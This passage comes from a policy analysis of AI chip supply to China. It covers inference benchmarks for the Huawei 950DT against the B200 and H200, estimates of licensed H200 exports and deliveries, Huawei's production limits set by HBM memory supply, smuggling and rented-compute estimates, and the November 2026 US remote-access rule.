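
| Users per chip | 950DT (tokens per second) | B200 (tokens per second) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 0.93 |
| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 0.65 |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 0.47 |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 0.36 |

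With eight users per chip, the 950DT nearly matches the B200 despite having half its memory bandwidth, probably because fixed delays in the software and links limit both chips. With 256 users, the 950DT falls further behind than its lower bandwidth would explain, so the B200's far greater arithmetic speed must be helping too. The columnist infers from the speed of 138 tokens per second that DeepSeek's live service runs at around 64 users per chip. At that load, the 950DT does a little under half as much work as the B200.

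DeepSeek did not publish a comparison with the H200, but SemiAnalysis's results allow a rough estimate. In 8 bits, a B200 did as much work as 1.7 to 1.9 H200s, so a 950DT would do about two-thirds as much work as an H200. If DeepSeek's B200 figures depend on 4-bit arithmetic, the Kimi result is a better guide. There, a B200 did the work of about four H200s, so a 950DT would do the work of about one and a half, because it can calculate in 4 bits and the H200 cannot. The estimate combines different models and different numbers of chips, so it suggests only that the 950DT and the H200 are in the same range for this kind of work.

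Other developers may not do as well as DeepSeek on the 950DT. DeepSeek designed its V4 models partly with Ascend chips in mind, according to Shan and colleagues, and its engineers spent months writing software for the chips. They have now published that software, which should help other companies, particularly those whose models resemble DeepSeek's.

### How inference makes models more capable

In reinforcement learning, generating attempts at problems can take more chip time than adjusting the model's weights. Suppose a developer trains DeepSeek-R1 for 1,000 rounds, each with 512 problems, 16 attempts per problem and 20,000 tokens per attempt. The model would have to generate 164 billion tokens. At the 1,943 tokens per second that Huawei measured, one 910C would take about 980 days, and a thousand would take about one day.

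The developer then uses the attempts to adjust the weights. R1 uses 37 billion weights per token, so this step takes 6 × 37 billion × 164 billion = 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 1,750 chip-days at 30 percent of the 910C's 16-bit speed. Writing the attempts therefore takes over a third of the total chip time. If the developer runs the chips at 67 tokens per second per user so that each attempt finishes sooner, writing takes about 3,500 chip-days, or two-thirds of the total.

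Speed per user matters here because a round of training often has to wait for the longest attempts. A 100,000-token attempt takes 83 minutes at 20 tokens per second and 25 minutes at 67. Over hundreds of rounds, the slower speed could add weeks to a project.

The two halves of the work can run on different chips, so a Chinese lab could generate the attempts on Ascends or H20s and save its H200s for adjusting the weights. It would have to copy the new weights to the Ascends or H20s regularly and check that small numerical differences between the two types of chip don't disrupt the training. For a lab with few H200s, that may well be worth the effort.

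Inference capacity also affects what a finished model can do. A model that reasons for 50,000 tokens before giving a 1,000-token answer generates about 50 times as many tokens as one that answers directly, and running 20 such models as a team multiplies the total again. Two companies with equally good models can therefore get different results if one has enough computing power to let its model work longer.

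Teams of agents also need a lot of memory. SemiAnalysis's newer benchmark replays real coding sessions in which the median prompt has 140,000 tokens, and a system with perfect storage could reuse 99.2 percent of the typical prompt. 卜 reports in *DeepSeek全面开源推理框架* that DeepSeek stores this reusable data, called KV caches, for three days for agents and seven days for chatbots, in a system of about 100 petabytes. That storage doesn't depend on imported AI chips.

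### Where the H200 is hardest to replace

Chinese chips are already good enough for serving an established model to many users, as long as the provider has time to tune the software. DeepSeek's live service is the best evidence. If a 950DT has two-thirds of an H200's serving capacity and costs about $20,000, the price Epoch AI assumes, it provides more than three times as much serving capacity per dollar as an H200 at October's mainland asking price. But Huawei can't yet make enough 950DTs, so an imported H200 could still add capacity even for work the 950DT does well.

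China's H20s remain useful for writing answers, but they are a poor choice for reading long prompts that the system has not seen before. Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, runs H20s in very large clusters, according to LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025). LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) shows that engineers were still working out how to serve DeepSeek's largest model on H20s in August 2026, using 16 chips for fast answers and 32 for high throughput.

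The H200 has a clearer advantage in work that consists mostly of processing prompts, such as analyzing a large collection of new documents. It processes prompts about twice as fast as a 950DT, at least at 8-bit precision. DeepSeek processes prompts on ordinary eight-chip machines and generates responses on systems of 64 to 128 chips, so in a service like this, H200 servers would be better suited to processing prompts than to generating responses.

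Labs developing new models would probably lose the most without the H200. Their models change too often for them to spend months tuning software for each version. They can also switch a cluster of H200s between training a model and generating the attempts it learns from in reinforcement learning. If they train on Nvidia chips, using the same chips for inference also avoids numerical differences that can disturb reinforcement learning.

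The H200 is less valuable for the very largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1,400 GB at 4 bits and don't fit in an eight-chip H200 server. SemiAnalysis reports that Hopper chips struggle to serve it at all. Huawei's large systems have more than enough memory for such models. Beijing also wants inference to run on Chinese chips. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2028, possibly by 2027.

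## How many chips could go to China, and how many arrived

Under the January rule, American companies could have sent China roughly 900,000 H200s, or AMD chips with the same computing power. By November 2026, between 20,000 and 90,000 had probably reached buyers in mainland China. Most of the difference is due to Beijing refusing large imports after Washington had approved them.

### How the 50 percent cap works

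To get a license under the easier review, an exporter has to show that a chip's exports to China and Macau will be at most 50 percent of its shipments to American customers for use in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security compares the two by total TPP, the combined arithmetic speed of all the chips. The American total covers shipments from the date the chip first went to commercial customers in the United States to the date of the license application.

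All H200s of the same version have the same TPP, so counting TPP is equivalent to counting chips. If Nvidia had shipped 1.7 million H200s for use in the United States by the day it applied, it could export 850,000.

Nvidia can export one more H200 for every two more it sells in the United States, with no fixed total or annual limit. The cap therefore keeps rising as long as US customers buy the chip, though more slowly as they move to Blackwell and Rubin.

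Only chips used in the United States raise the ceiling, so H200s that an American cloud company installs in Ireland do not. Each product also has its own ceiling, so Nvidia cannot use its Blackwell sales or AMD's unused allowance to export more H200s.

Nvidia does not publish sales figures for individual chip models, so outsiders have to estimate the maximum number that could go to China. BIS receives the figures from the exporter and says it will routinely check the exporter's certifications.

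### Where the estimate of 900,000 comes from

The best-known estimate comes from CNAS, which assumed in January that Nvidia had sold about two million H200s worldwide, 85 percent of them to American customers. Exports to China would be capped at half of those 1.7 million American sales, or 850,000 chips. AMD's MI325X sales were equivalent to 97,000 H200s. If American customers also bought 85 percent of those, AMD could export some 31,000 MI325Xs, equivalent to 41,000 H200s. The two ceilings add up to the equivalent of 891,000 H200s, which CNAS describes as nearly 900,000.

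The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another American think tank, puts the ceiling at almost the same number, about 890,000, in *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*. It bases this on American sales of a little under two million chips "last year." But the rule counts all sales since the H200 launched in 2024, so if Nvidia sold that many in 2025 alone, the ceiling was higher.

The result depends heavily on two inputs that nobody outside Nvidia knows well, total sales and the American share:

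| Assumption | Ceiling (H200-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| CNAS's inputs | 891,000 |
| 70 percent of sales went to American users instead of 85 percent | 734,000 |
| Nvidia sold 1.5 million H200s instead of 2 million | 679,000 |
| Nvidia sold 2.5 million H200s | 1,104,000 |
| American sales continued for six more months at the early 2026 pace | 1,191,000 |
| Every newly eligible chip counts | 2,300,000 |

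The American share is probably the less reliable of the two inputs. Large American cloud companies buy chips for data centers worldwide, so it is easy to mistake their purchases for chips that will be used in the United States.

IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* estimates that the ceiling would at first rise by 150,000 chips a quarter, which implies that Americans were still buying about 300,000 H200s a quarter. By late March, the ceiling would have passed a million. This agrees with a report the Institute for Progress published that month, which estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips, nearly all of them H200s (IFP, 2026).

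CNAS's figure of 2.3 million includes all the chips that the rule newly allows, presumably many of them H100s. IAPS thinks chips other than the H200 are unlikely to be exported, because the 25 percent duty does not seem to cover them and the US government would collect nothing.

900,000 is therefore a reasonable estimate for January 2026, but the real number could easily have been 200,000 higher or lower. By the summer it was probably above a million.

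### Chinese orders and Nvidia's supply

Chinese companies wanted more H200s than the cap allowed. According to The Deep Dive's *Nvidia Halts China-Bound H200 Production, Pivots TSMC Capacity to Next-Gen Vera Rubin*, Nvidia had recorded total Chinese demand of more than two million chips. Companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had together requested more than 400,000. Catenaa's *China Blocks Nvidia H200 Supplier Shipments Halting Output* (2026) cites a January report in the Financial Times that Nvidia had expected more than a million orders from Chinese clients.

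These figures probably measure different things. Buyers often ask for more than they need when a product is scarce, and Chinese companies lost little by expressing interest in chips their government might never let in. The most conservative measure of demand is the 400,000 chips requested by named companies, which would still cost about $11 billion at the reported price of $27,000 each.

Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock, according to The Deep Dive. It could have filled those requests for 400,000 chips immediately, but it would have had to make another 200,000 to reach the ceiling of 900,000.

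New production would have used parts that Nvidia also needs for its better chips. IFP estimates that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s, because both use the same stacks of high-bandwidth memory and the B200 needs more of them. Those 75,000 B200s would do as much arithmetic as about 170,000 H200s, so for each H200 exported, other customers would have to wait for about 1.7 times its computing power. This is a worst case, since IFP assumes that memory makers cannot increase their output at all. It also applies only to newly made chips, because the 700,000 in stock already had their memory.

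Nvidia's suppliers had worked around the clock to prepare for shipments as early as March, Catenaa reports. They paused production in January, when Chinese customs blocked the chips. By March, Nvidia had stopped making H200s for China and moved the TSMC capacity to its Vera Rubin chips.

### Washington approves and Beijing refuses

Beijing reacted to the January rule within days. Customs authorities told customs agents that the H200 was not allowed into the country, and officials summoned Chinese technology companies to warn them against buying it, according to Catenaa.

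On 24 February, David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told a House committee that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). It had still sold none by mid-May. By then, the US government had licensed about ten Chinese companies to buy the chip, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com, according to TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026).

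Reports differ on how many chips each company could buy. The Financial Times put the limit at 100,000, while Particle.news' *U.S. Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to Chinese Tech Giants, Deliveries Still Stalled* put it at 75,000, which the Trump administration had reportedly been considering since March.

The Commerce Department had approved about 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips by the end of May, a total that fits a limit of 100,000 H200s per company more easily than a limit of 75,000. At the lower limit, ten companies could buy only 750,000 H200s, and AMD's own ceiling was probably too low for it to supply the other 129,000 chips as MI325Xs. The lower limit could still be right if there were a few more buyers or if the total includes weaker chips that also need a license.

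Whichever limit applied, Washington had approved almost as many chips as CNAS thought the cap allowed. After that, US policy no longer kept the chips out of China.

Beijing loosened its position slightly in the summer. According to AsiaOne, The Information reported in July that officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited quantities of H200s for training. The approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, and Beijing wanted the companies to use Chinese processors for inference where possible.

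Beijing could thus let in the foreign chips for the work where Chinese chips are weakest and still keep most of the market for domestic suppliers. A limit of 200,000 chips is less than a quarter of the number Washington had approved.

### The first deliveries

A US official testified in July that exports to China had been minimal. The first reported deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent, which had each received about 10,000 H200s by August.

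One person told Reuters, in a report published by AsiaOne, that several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 chips by early November. ByteDance and Tencent are presumably among them, so adding their chips separately would count them twice. If "several" means two to five companies, the total is about 20,000 to 50,000 chips.

This range is weakly supported because it depends on one anonymous person's round number and a guess about what "several" means. It also leaves out smaller buyers and the chips that reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes. Three people told Reuters about such shipments and said the quantities were small.

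Even the top of the range is only about 6 percent of the chips that Washington had approved.

### Checking deliveries against Nvidia's revenue

Nvidia's accounts provide a check that does not depend on anonymous sources. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, said on 17 November that licensed sales of Hopper products to Chinese data centers had brought in $2.4 billion in the August–October quarter, according to AsiaOne. At $27,000 per chip, that would pay for about 89,000 H200s.

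The estimate changes with the price:

| Average price per chip | H200s for $2.4 billion |
|---|---|
| $20,000 | 120,000 |
| $27,000 | 89,000 |
| $33,750 (with the 25 percent duty added) | 71,000 |
| $48,000 | 50,000 |
| $120,000 | 20,000 |

Even if Nvidia had sold 50,000 chips, it would have had to charge $48,000 each to earn the revenue, far more than the reported price. The sales therefore probably included chips that the press did not report. Some of these may have gone to other licensed buyers. If nine of the ten licensed companies had received 10,000 chips each, the total would have been 90,000, almost exactly the number estimated from the revenue.

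The number of H200s that reached the mainland could also be lower than 89,000. Nvidia's category of licensed Hopper products could include equipment sold with the chips, as well as H20s, which belong to the same generation. Nvidia may also have counted chips as sold to China when they had only reached a buyer's warehouse in Hong Kong.

Sales in the previous quarter would add little. China reportedly accounted for less than 1 percent of Nvidia's $89 billion in data-center revenue from May to July. That amount would cover at most 33,000 H200s, and the July testimony suggests the actual number was much lower.

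A range of 20,000 to 90,000 H200s covers both the reports and the revenue figures. The reports firmly support the lower end, and the upper end would be correct if nearly all the revenue came from H200s that entered the mainland. Licensed sales to China made up only 2.2 percent of the $107.6 billion in data-center revenue that Nvidia reported for the August–October quarter.

### The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong

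The reported stock of about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong was far larger than the number delivered and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue. At $27,000 each, those chips would be worth $16.2 billion, nearly seven times the licensed sales Nvidia reported for August to October. If Chinese companies had already bought them all, Nvidia should have reported much more revenue from China.

One explanation is that Nvidia still owned most of the chips. A company normally records revenue only when the customer takes control of the product, so chips without a buyer would not appear in its sales. The size of the stock fits this explanation well. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s early in the year, and subtracting the 89,000 that the revenue would pay for leaves 611,000. The match may be a coincidence, since Nvidia was also selling H200s to customers elsewhere.

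But it would be strange for Nvidia to send so many unsold chips to Hong Kong. The nonrefundable 25 percent duty on $16.2 billion of chips would be about $4 billion. Few companies would pay that before knowing whether Beijing would let the chips in, especially when it had reportedly indicated it would allow fewer than 200,000.

The figure may also be too high or include chips that came by other routes. Two people gave it to Reuters, and neither Nvidia nor the Hong Kong government commented. The report of the stockpile is plausible but unconfirmed, and the revenue figure is firmer evidence.

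If Beijing changed its mind, these chips could reach Chinese data centers much faster than newly made ones. US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, according to Morrison Foerster, so the chips could probably move from Hong Kong to the mainland without another American export license as long as the buyer stayed the same. A licensed buyer that gave up waiting would need a new license to sell its chips to another Chinese company. It would be unlikely to get one, because the Bureau of Industry and Security kept the presumption of denial for transfers within China.

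### Nvidia stops shipping

When Kress reported the $2.4 billion in sales, she also said Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper data-center products to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne.

Kress said that shipments had stopped, which went further than the company's usual caution about China. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's regulatory filing, says that the forecast for the next quarter assumes no revenue from data-center computing products in China. That assumption alone is weak evidence, because Nvidia made the same one for August to October and then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips.

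Beijing's restrictions are the simplest explanation. If 600,000 chips were already waiting in Hong Kong, Nvidia had no reason to send more. The company could also earn more by using its supplies for newer products, which had a long backlog of orders.

Politics may have contributed to the halt. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for months for permission to sell the H200 to China, had resigned as chief executive the week before. Harvey Jones, the new chair, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace," according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). BIS had also filed its new rule on remote access to advanced chips the day before Kress spoke, but that rule mainly concerns data centers outside China, and Kress did not connect it to the halt.

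The halt Kress described concerns shipments to China, and under American rules the chips stored in Hong Kong were already in China. Their owners could therefore still move them to the mainland if Beijing approved, even if Nvidia never shipped another H200. If Beijing kept refusing, the owners could try to sell them in other countries, where the H200 still has buyers, but they would need American permission to re-export them and could not recover the duty.

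Nvidia has other products to sell in China. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, according to an October Reuters report cited by AsiaOne. These cards are less powerful than the H200 and comply with the export rules. Kress's statement about the halt did not cover them because they are not Hopper products.

### Scenarios for the rest of the analysis

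Each row of this table assumes a different total number of H200s reaching mainland China. The B200 column gives the number of B200s that together have the same peak 8-bit speed, and the power column gives the servers' maximum power draw, excluding cooling.

| H200s in mainland China | Basis | B200s with the same speed | Value at $27,000 each | Power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 to 50,000 | Reported deliveries by November 2026 | 9,000 to 22,000 | $0.5 billion to $1.4 billion | 26 to 64 |
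| 90,000 | Highest likely deliveries, based on Nvidia's revenue | 40,000 | $2.4 billion | 115 |
| 200,000 | Upper limit of Beijing's reported approvals for training | 88,000 | $5.4 billion | 256 |
| 600,000 | Reported Hong Kong stock | 264,000 | $16.2 billion | 768 |
| 900,000 | Estimated American ceiling in January 2026 | 396,000 | $24.3 billion | 1,152 |

The first two rows describe what probably happened. Reaching 200,000 would require Beijing to admit some of the chips in Hong Kong, which it could do without Nvidia's help or a change in its reported policy. Reaching 600,000 would require Beijing to abandon its limit. The last scenario would also require Nvidia to resume shipments, and probably to make more H200s in place of newer chips.

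The table leaves out AMD, whose ceiling would add less than 5 percent to the largest scenario. It also counts every chip as installed and running. After delivery, buyers still need servers, network equipment and electricity to run the chips, so the computing power in use at any moment will be somewhat lower than the total for all delivered chips.

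## What computing power China has without the H200

China will probably end 2026 with AI chips equal to about 3.1 million H100s, not counting H200s sold under the January rule. The total could plausibly be from 2.5 to 4.2 million, mainly because nobody knows how many chips smugglers have brought in. Chinese companies were also renting the equivalent of roughly another million H100s abroad before the United States tightened its rules in November.

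In these H100-equivalents, an H200 counts as one.

### How many chips China makes

Huawei supplies most of the computing power China gets from Chinese-designed chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* attempts to count every chip Chinese companies had obtained by about the end of 2025. It estimates that the Chinese-designed chips total 904,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei's Ascend chips make up 701,000 of that. Alibaba's T-Head is next, with 470,000 chips equal to only 70,500 H100-equivalents, followed by Cambricon (44,000), Hygon (27,000) and Baidu's Kunlunxin (26,000). Five smaller companies together add about 37,000.

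Estimates of Huawei's annual output differ by a factor of four for 2025 alone. These are the main ones, in finished chips:

| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 (all Chinese AI chips) | 200,000 | not given | not given |
| McGuire, median case, December 2025 | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| McGuire, high case, December 2025 | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
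| SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000 to 300,000 with Chinese memory only | not given |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million | not given |

The SemiAnalysis forecast comes from *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). McGuire attributes to SemiAnalysis a much lower figure of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025. That looks like a mix-up of years, since SemiAnalysis gave nearly the same range for 2026, assuming Huawei would have no foreign memory.

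The higher estimates for 2025 are more convincing. If most of the CloudMatrix systems that Huawei had deployed by September 2026 were full, they alone would hold nearly 400,000 910Cs, and Huawei also sells the chip in other servers. The Commerce Department's figure would be about right only if it excluded chips with foreign parts, which made up a large share of the total in 2025.

### Why memory limits production

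To make an Ascend chip, Huawei needs working processor dies, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and a package that joins them. The scarcest part limits how many chips it can make.

Processor dies were the scarcest part until recently. SMIC struggled to make large dies without defects, so in 2024 and 2025 Huawei relied on a stock of more than 2.9 million dies that TSMC had made for it in violation of export controls. Huawei's Ascend 910B uses one die and its 910C uses two. According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Those chips contain roughly 2 million dies, so the TSMC stock could have supplied all of them, even if Huawei ruined some in packaging.

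SMIC has since expanded. Patel and colleagues conservatively forecast that it would be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2026, up from 45,000 a year earlier. By a rough calculation, Huawei needs about 6 percent of that capacity for its Ascend 950s. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.07 million of them in 2026, which takes 2.14 million working dies. A wafer has room for about 140 dies of that size. If only 35 percent of them work, each wafer yields 49, and Huawei needs about 3,600 wafers a month. SMIC also makes phone processors and other companies' AI chips, but its output would have to fall far short of these figures before the supply of dies limited AI chip production again.

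HBM is much harder to get. Only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make it in large volumes. The United States announced controls on HBM exports to China on 2 December 2024, and they took full effect at the end of the month. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates, according to Patel and colleagues. Earlier shipments and other suppliers brought the total China accumulated to 13 million.

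A 910C needs eight of these 16 GB stacks, so 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI estimates how many were left for 2026:

- Huawei received 80 percent of the stock, or 10.4 million stacks.
- It had already made about 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs. If a fifth of the chips failed in packaging, they used up 7.6 million stacks.
- The remaining 2.8 million stacks would make about 280,000 more 910Cs, after the same losses.

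Epoch AI adds 150,000 Huawei 910Cs to its estimate to account for HBM smuggled in 2025, which brings the total for 2026 to 430,000. It assumes the stockpile is gone after that.

China's requests in trade talks with the United States are further evidence that memory is the bottleneck. In 2025, Chinese officials asked for looser controls on HBM but not for access to TSMC or chipmaking machines, according to Patel and colleagues. SemiAnalysis calculated that with unlimited memory, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026.

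China's main hope for replacing foreign HBM is CXMT, its largest memory maker. At the end of 2025, CXMT was starting only about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM. SemiAnalysis expects that to rise to 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Turning a memory wafer into a finished AI chip takes about five months, so only wafers that CXMT started by July could become Ascend chips in 2026, and most of the year's expansion came too late to increase that year's chip production.

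Epoch AI estimates that CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, supplied enough HBM for about 240,000 of Huawei's 950DTs in 2026. A year earlier, SemiAnalysis had predicted enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. The two chips hold different amounts of memory, so the forecasts are easier to compare in gigabytes. Epoch AI's comes to about 23 million and SemiAnalysis's to at least 32 million. Much of the difference comes from Epoch AI's assumption that Huawei gets only three-quarters of CXMT's HBM because Cambricon, Alibaba and others compete for it.

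### How the 2025 forecasts held up

SemiAnalysis predicted that without smuggled memory, Huawei would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025. Epoch AI's estimate is that output nearly doubled to 1.5 million, which agrees with a Wall Street Journal report of how many Huawei expected to ship. Half of the chips are 950PRs, which don't appear to use HBM at all:

| Chip | Memory source | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
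|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | about 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | about 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | about 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | about 880,000 |

SemiAnalysis was therefore right about the bottleneck, and output of Ascend chips with HBM fell slightly, from 800,000 to 750,000. But it misjudged how Huawei would respond. Its report dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, and Huawei designed the 950PR around that memory, mainly to process prompts.

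Epoch AI's estimate falls between McGuire's median forecast of one million chips and the high case of two million. Nobody can check that estimate against published sales, and its figure for smuggled HBM is especially speculative.

Chip counts also overstate Huawei's progress. The number of chips it produced nearly doubled in 2026, but the computing power they provided grew by only 50 to 60 percent, because a 950 has about half an H100's arithmetic speed, while a 910C has about 80 percent.

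Other Chinese companies probably added about 220,000 H100-equivalents, if Huawei kept the 80 percent share of Chinese production that Epoch AI assumes elsewhere. That would bring China's total production in 2026 to about 1.1 million.

Huawei may not produce much more computing power in 2027 than in 2026. With its planned expansion, CXMT could supply Huawei with three to four times as much HBM as in 2026, enough for around 830,000 950DTs, or 430,000 H100-equivalents. If Huawei also made another 750,000 950PRs, its output would be about 800,000 H100-equivalents, slightly less than in 2026, because most of the new memory would only replace the exhausted stockpile. This rough projection leaves out better yields and further smuggling. McGuire's median case for 2027 is two million 950s, or about a million H100-equivalents. For 2028, Epoch AI expects just under a million H100-equivalents from Chinese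 HBM alone.

Nearly all of this output should stay in China. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported in September that Huawei had paused its plans to sell AI chips worldwide because it could not meet demand at home. The export cluster that opened in November used at most a few thousand chips.

### Foreign chips bought legally

Chinese companies bought foreign chips worth about 460,000 H100-equivalents before the January rule, according to ChinaTalk, with a range of 395,000 to 570,000. Each time Washington tightened its controls, Nvidia designed a new chip to fit under them:

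| Chip | When China could buy it | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Until October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | Until October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | Until October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | Until April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD chips | Various | 35,500 | 22,000 |

The AMD figure is probably too high because it counts each MI308X, AMD's counterpart to the H20, as two-thirds of an H100. A chip that powerful would have been far above the export limits. Correcting the figure would hardly change the total.

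Measured by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic speed, China's 1.5 million H20s equal about 1.8 million H100s, while the roughly 600,000 H200s reported in Hong Kong would equal about 860,000. The H20s therefore provide more capacity for generating text than that whole stockpile would, at least on paper.

### Smuggled chips

Estimates of smuggled computing power vary widely and can change a lot with new evidence. ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. Including 140,000 for 2024, ChinaTalk's two-year total is 452,000, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million.

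Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher total for the same two years, 660,000 H100 equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The two estimates are closer in the number of chips, at 378,000 and 466,000. Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each counted as about 2.5 H100s.

Public allegations of smuggling cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. To estimate the true total, Epoch AI assumes that journalists and investigators detected between 10 and 80 percent of the smuggling, most likely about 25 percent, and then subtracts chips that may never have reached China. This gives a median of 530,000. As a check, Epoch AI makes a separate estimate from the number of sellers in China and how much each one sells, which gives 700,000. The agreement is reassuring, but both methods rely heavily on guesses about what reporters and investigators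 missed.

Customs records are a partial check on both totals. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the price in the Supermicro case. That is well below either total, but it covers only trade with Malaysia.

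Epoch AI's estimate is better here because it draws on more individual cases and converts each chip model separately. Smuggled chips may be less useful than legal ones in large clusters, since Nvidia will not service them. Neither estimate covers 2026, when smuggling at the 2025 pace would have added almost 500,000 H100-equivalents. The actual number may be much lower because investigators disrupted several large operations.

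### The order for three million graphics cards

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 cards, which could add more computing power than any single smuggling scheme. The cards' combined list price is more than $35 billion, according to AsiaOne, or nearly $12,000 per card.

The RTX Pro 5500 complies with the export rules, which limit its speed. Nvidia normally needs a license to sell China any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and the limits are lower for many data-center chips. The card therefore probably has at most 30 percent of the H200's TPP of 15,832. At 30 percent, three million cards would provide about 900,000 H100-equivalents, as much computing power as all the H200s the January rule would have allowed. If the card is only as fast as the H20, three million would provide about 450,000.

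Its memory is probably much slower than the H200's as well. The RTX Pro 6000, a higher model in the same line, uses graphics memory instead of HBM and reads it at 1.6 TB/s, a third of the H200's speed. The 6000 holds 96 GB, so a lower model is unlikely to come close to the H200's 141 GB. Cards of this type also lack the H200's fast links between chips, so they are poorly suited to training large models. They are better for smaller models and for processing prompts.

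Even at the highest speed the rules allow, the cards would cost about $38,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with $27,000 for an H200 at Nvidia's reported price. Chinese companies are unlikely to have placed such an order if they could get enough H200s or Ascends. The baseline leaves the cards out because they have only been ordered so far.

### Computing power rented abroad

A Chinese company can also rent American chips in another country's data centers and use them over the internet. Export controls did not clearly cover this before November 2026, because no chip entered China.

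ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had access to about 1.03 million H100-equivalents by renting computing power abroad, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. This is its largest estimate for any source, and also its most uncertain. The largest contributor is a group of projects in Southeast Asia, particularly a ByteDance cluster run by the American company Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk adds ranges for Tencent's and Alibaba's projects and for data centers in the United States, Europe and elsewhere in Asia, and increases the total to allow for undiscovered rentals. It asked all four major American cloud companies what share of their computing power served Chinese firms, but none would say.

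Enough computing power was available to rent for the estimate to be possible. Of about 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 through 2025, about 9 million were available to rent, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a 2026 analysis. The estimate implies that Chinese companies were renting about 11 percent of those.

Much of this capacity consists of newer chips than China can legally buy, including Blackwells. The US government worries that Chinese companies use such chips to train their best models, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). ChinaTalk doubts that they can use rented chips for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data between China and the data centers. This seems mistaken, because the chips need fast connections to one another during training,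 but the engineers can be on another continent. A more serious problem is that the capacity is spread across many sites, and only the largest could handle a leading model's training run. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad could also hinder training.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

On 15 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around chip controls by using data centers in other countries. BIS (2026) said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule.

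Anyone exporting, reexporting or transferring an advanced AI chip now needs a license if they know it will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million TPP (total processing performance), equal to about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. A provider cannot avoid it by splitting the work among linked data centers, because the rule counts their computing power together. Providing a million H100-equivalents while staying below the threshold would take more than 1,300 unlinked data centers.

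The rule also covers chips whose owner changes their use after export. A data center that bought chips for local customers would need a license before using them to provide that much computing power to Chinese customers. The rule exempts commercial recommenders, presumably the systems that choose which videos or products to show people. This exception could matter a lot to ByteDance.

A separate provision requires licenses for all advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has an American parent company and the exporter reports the sale.

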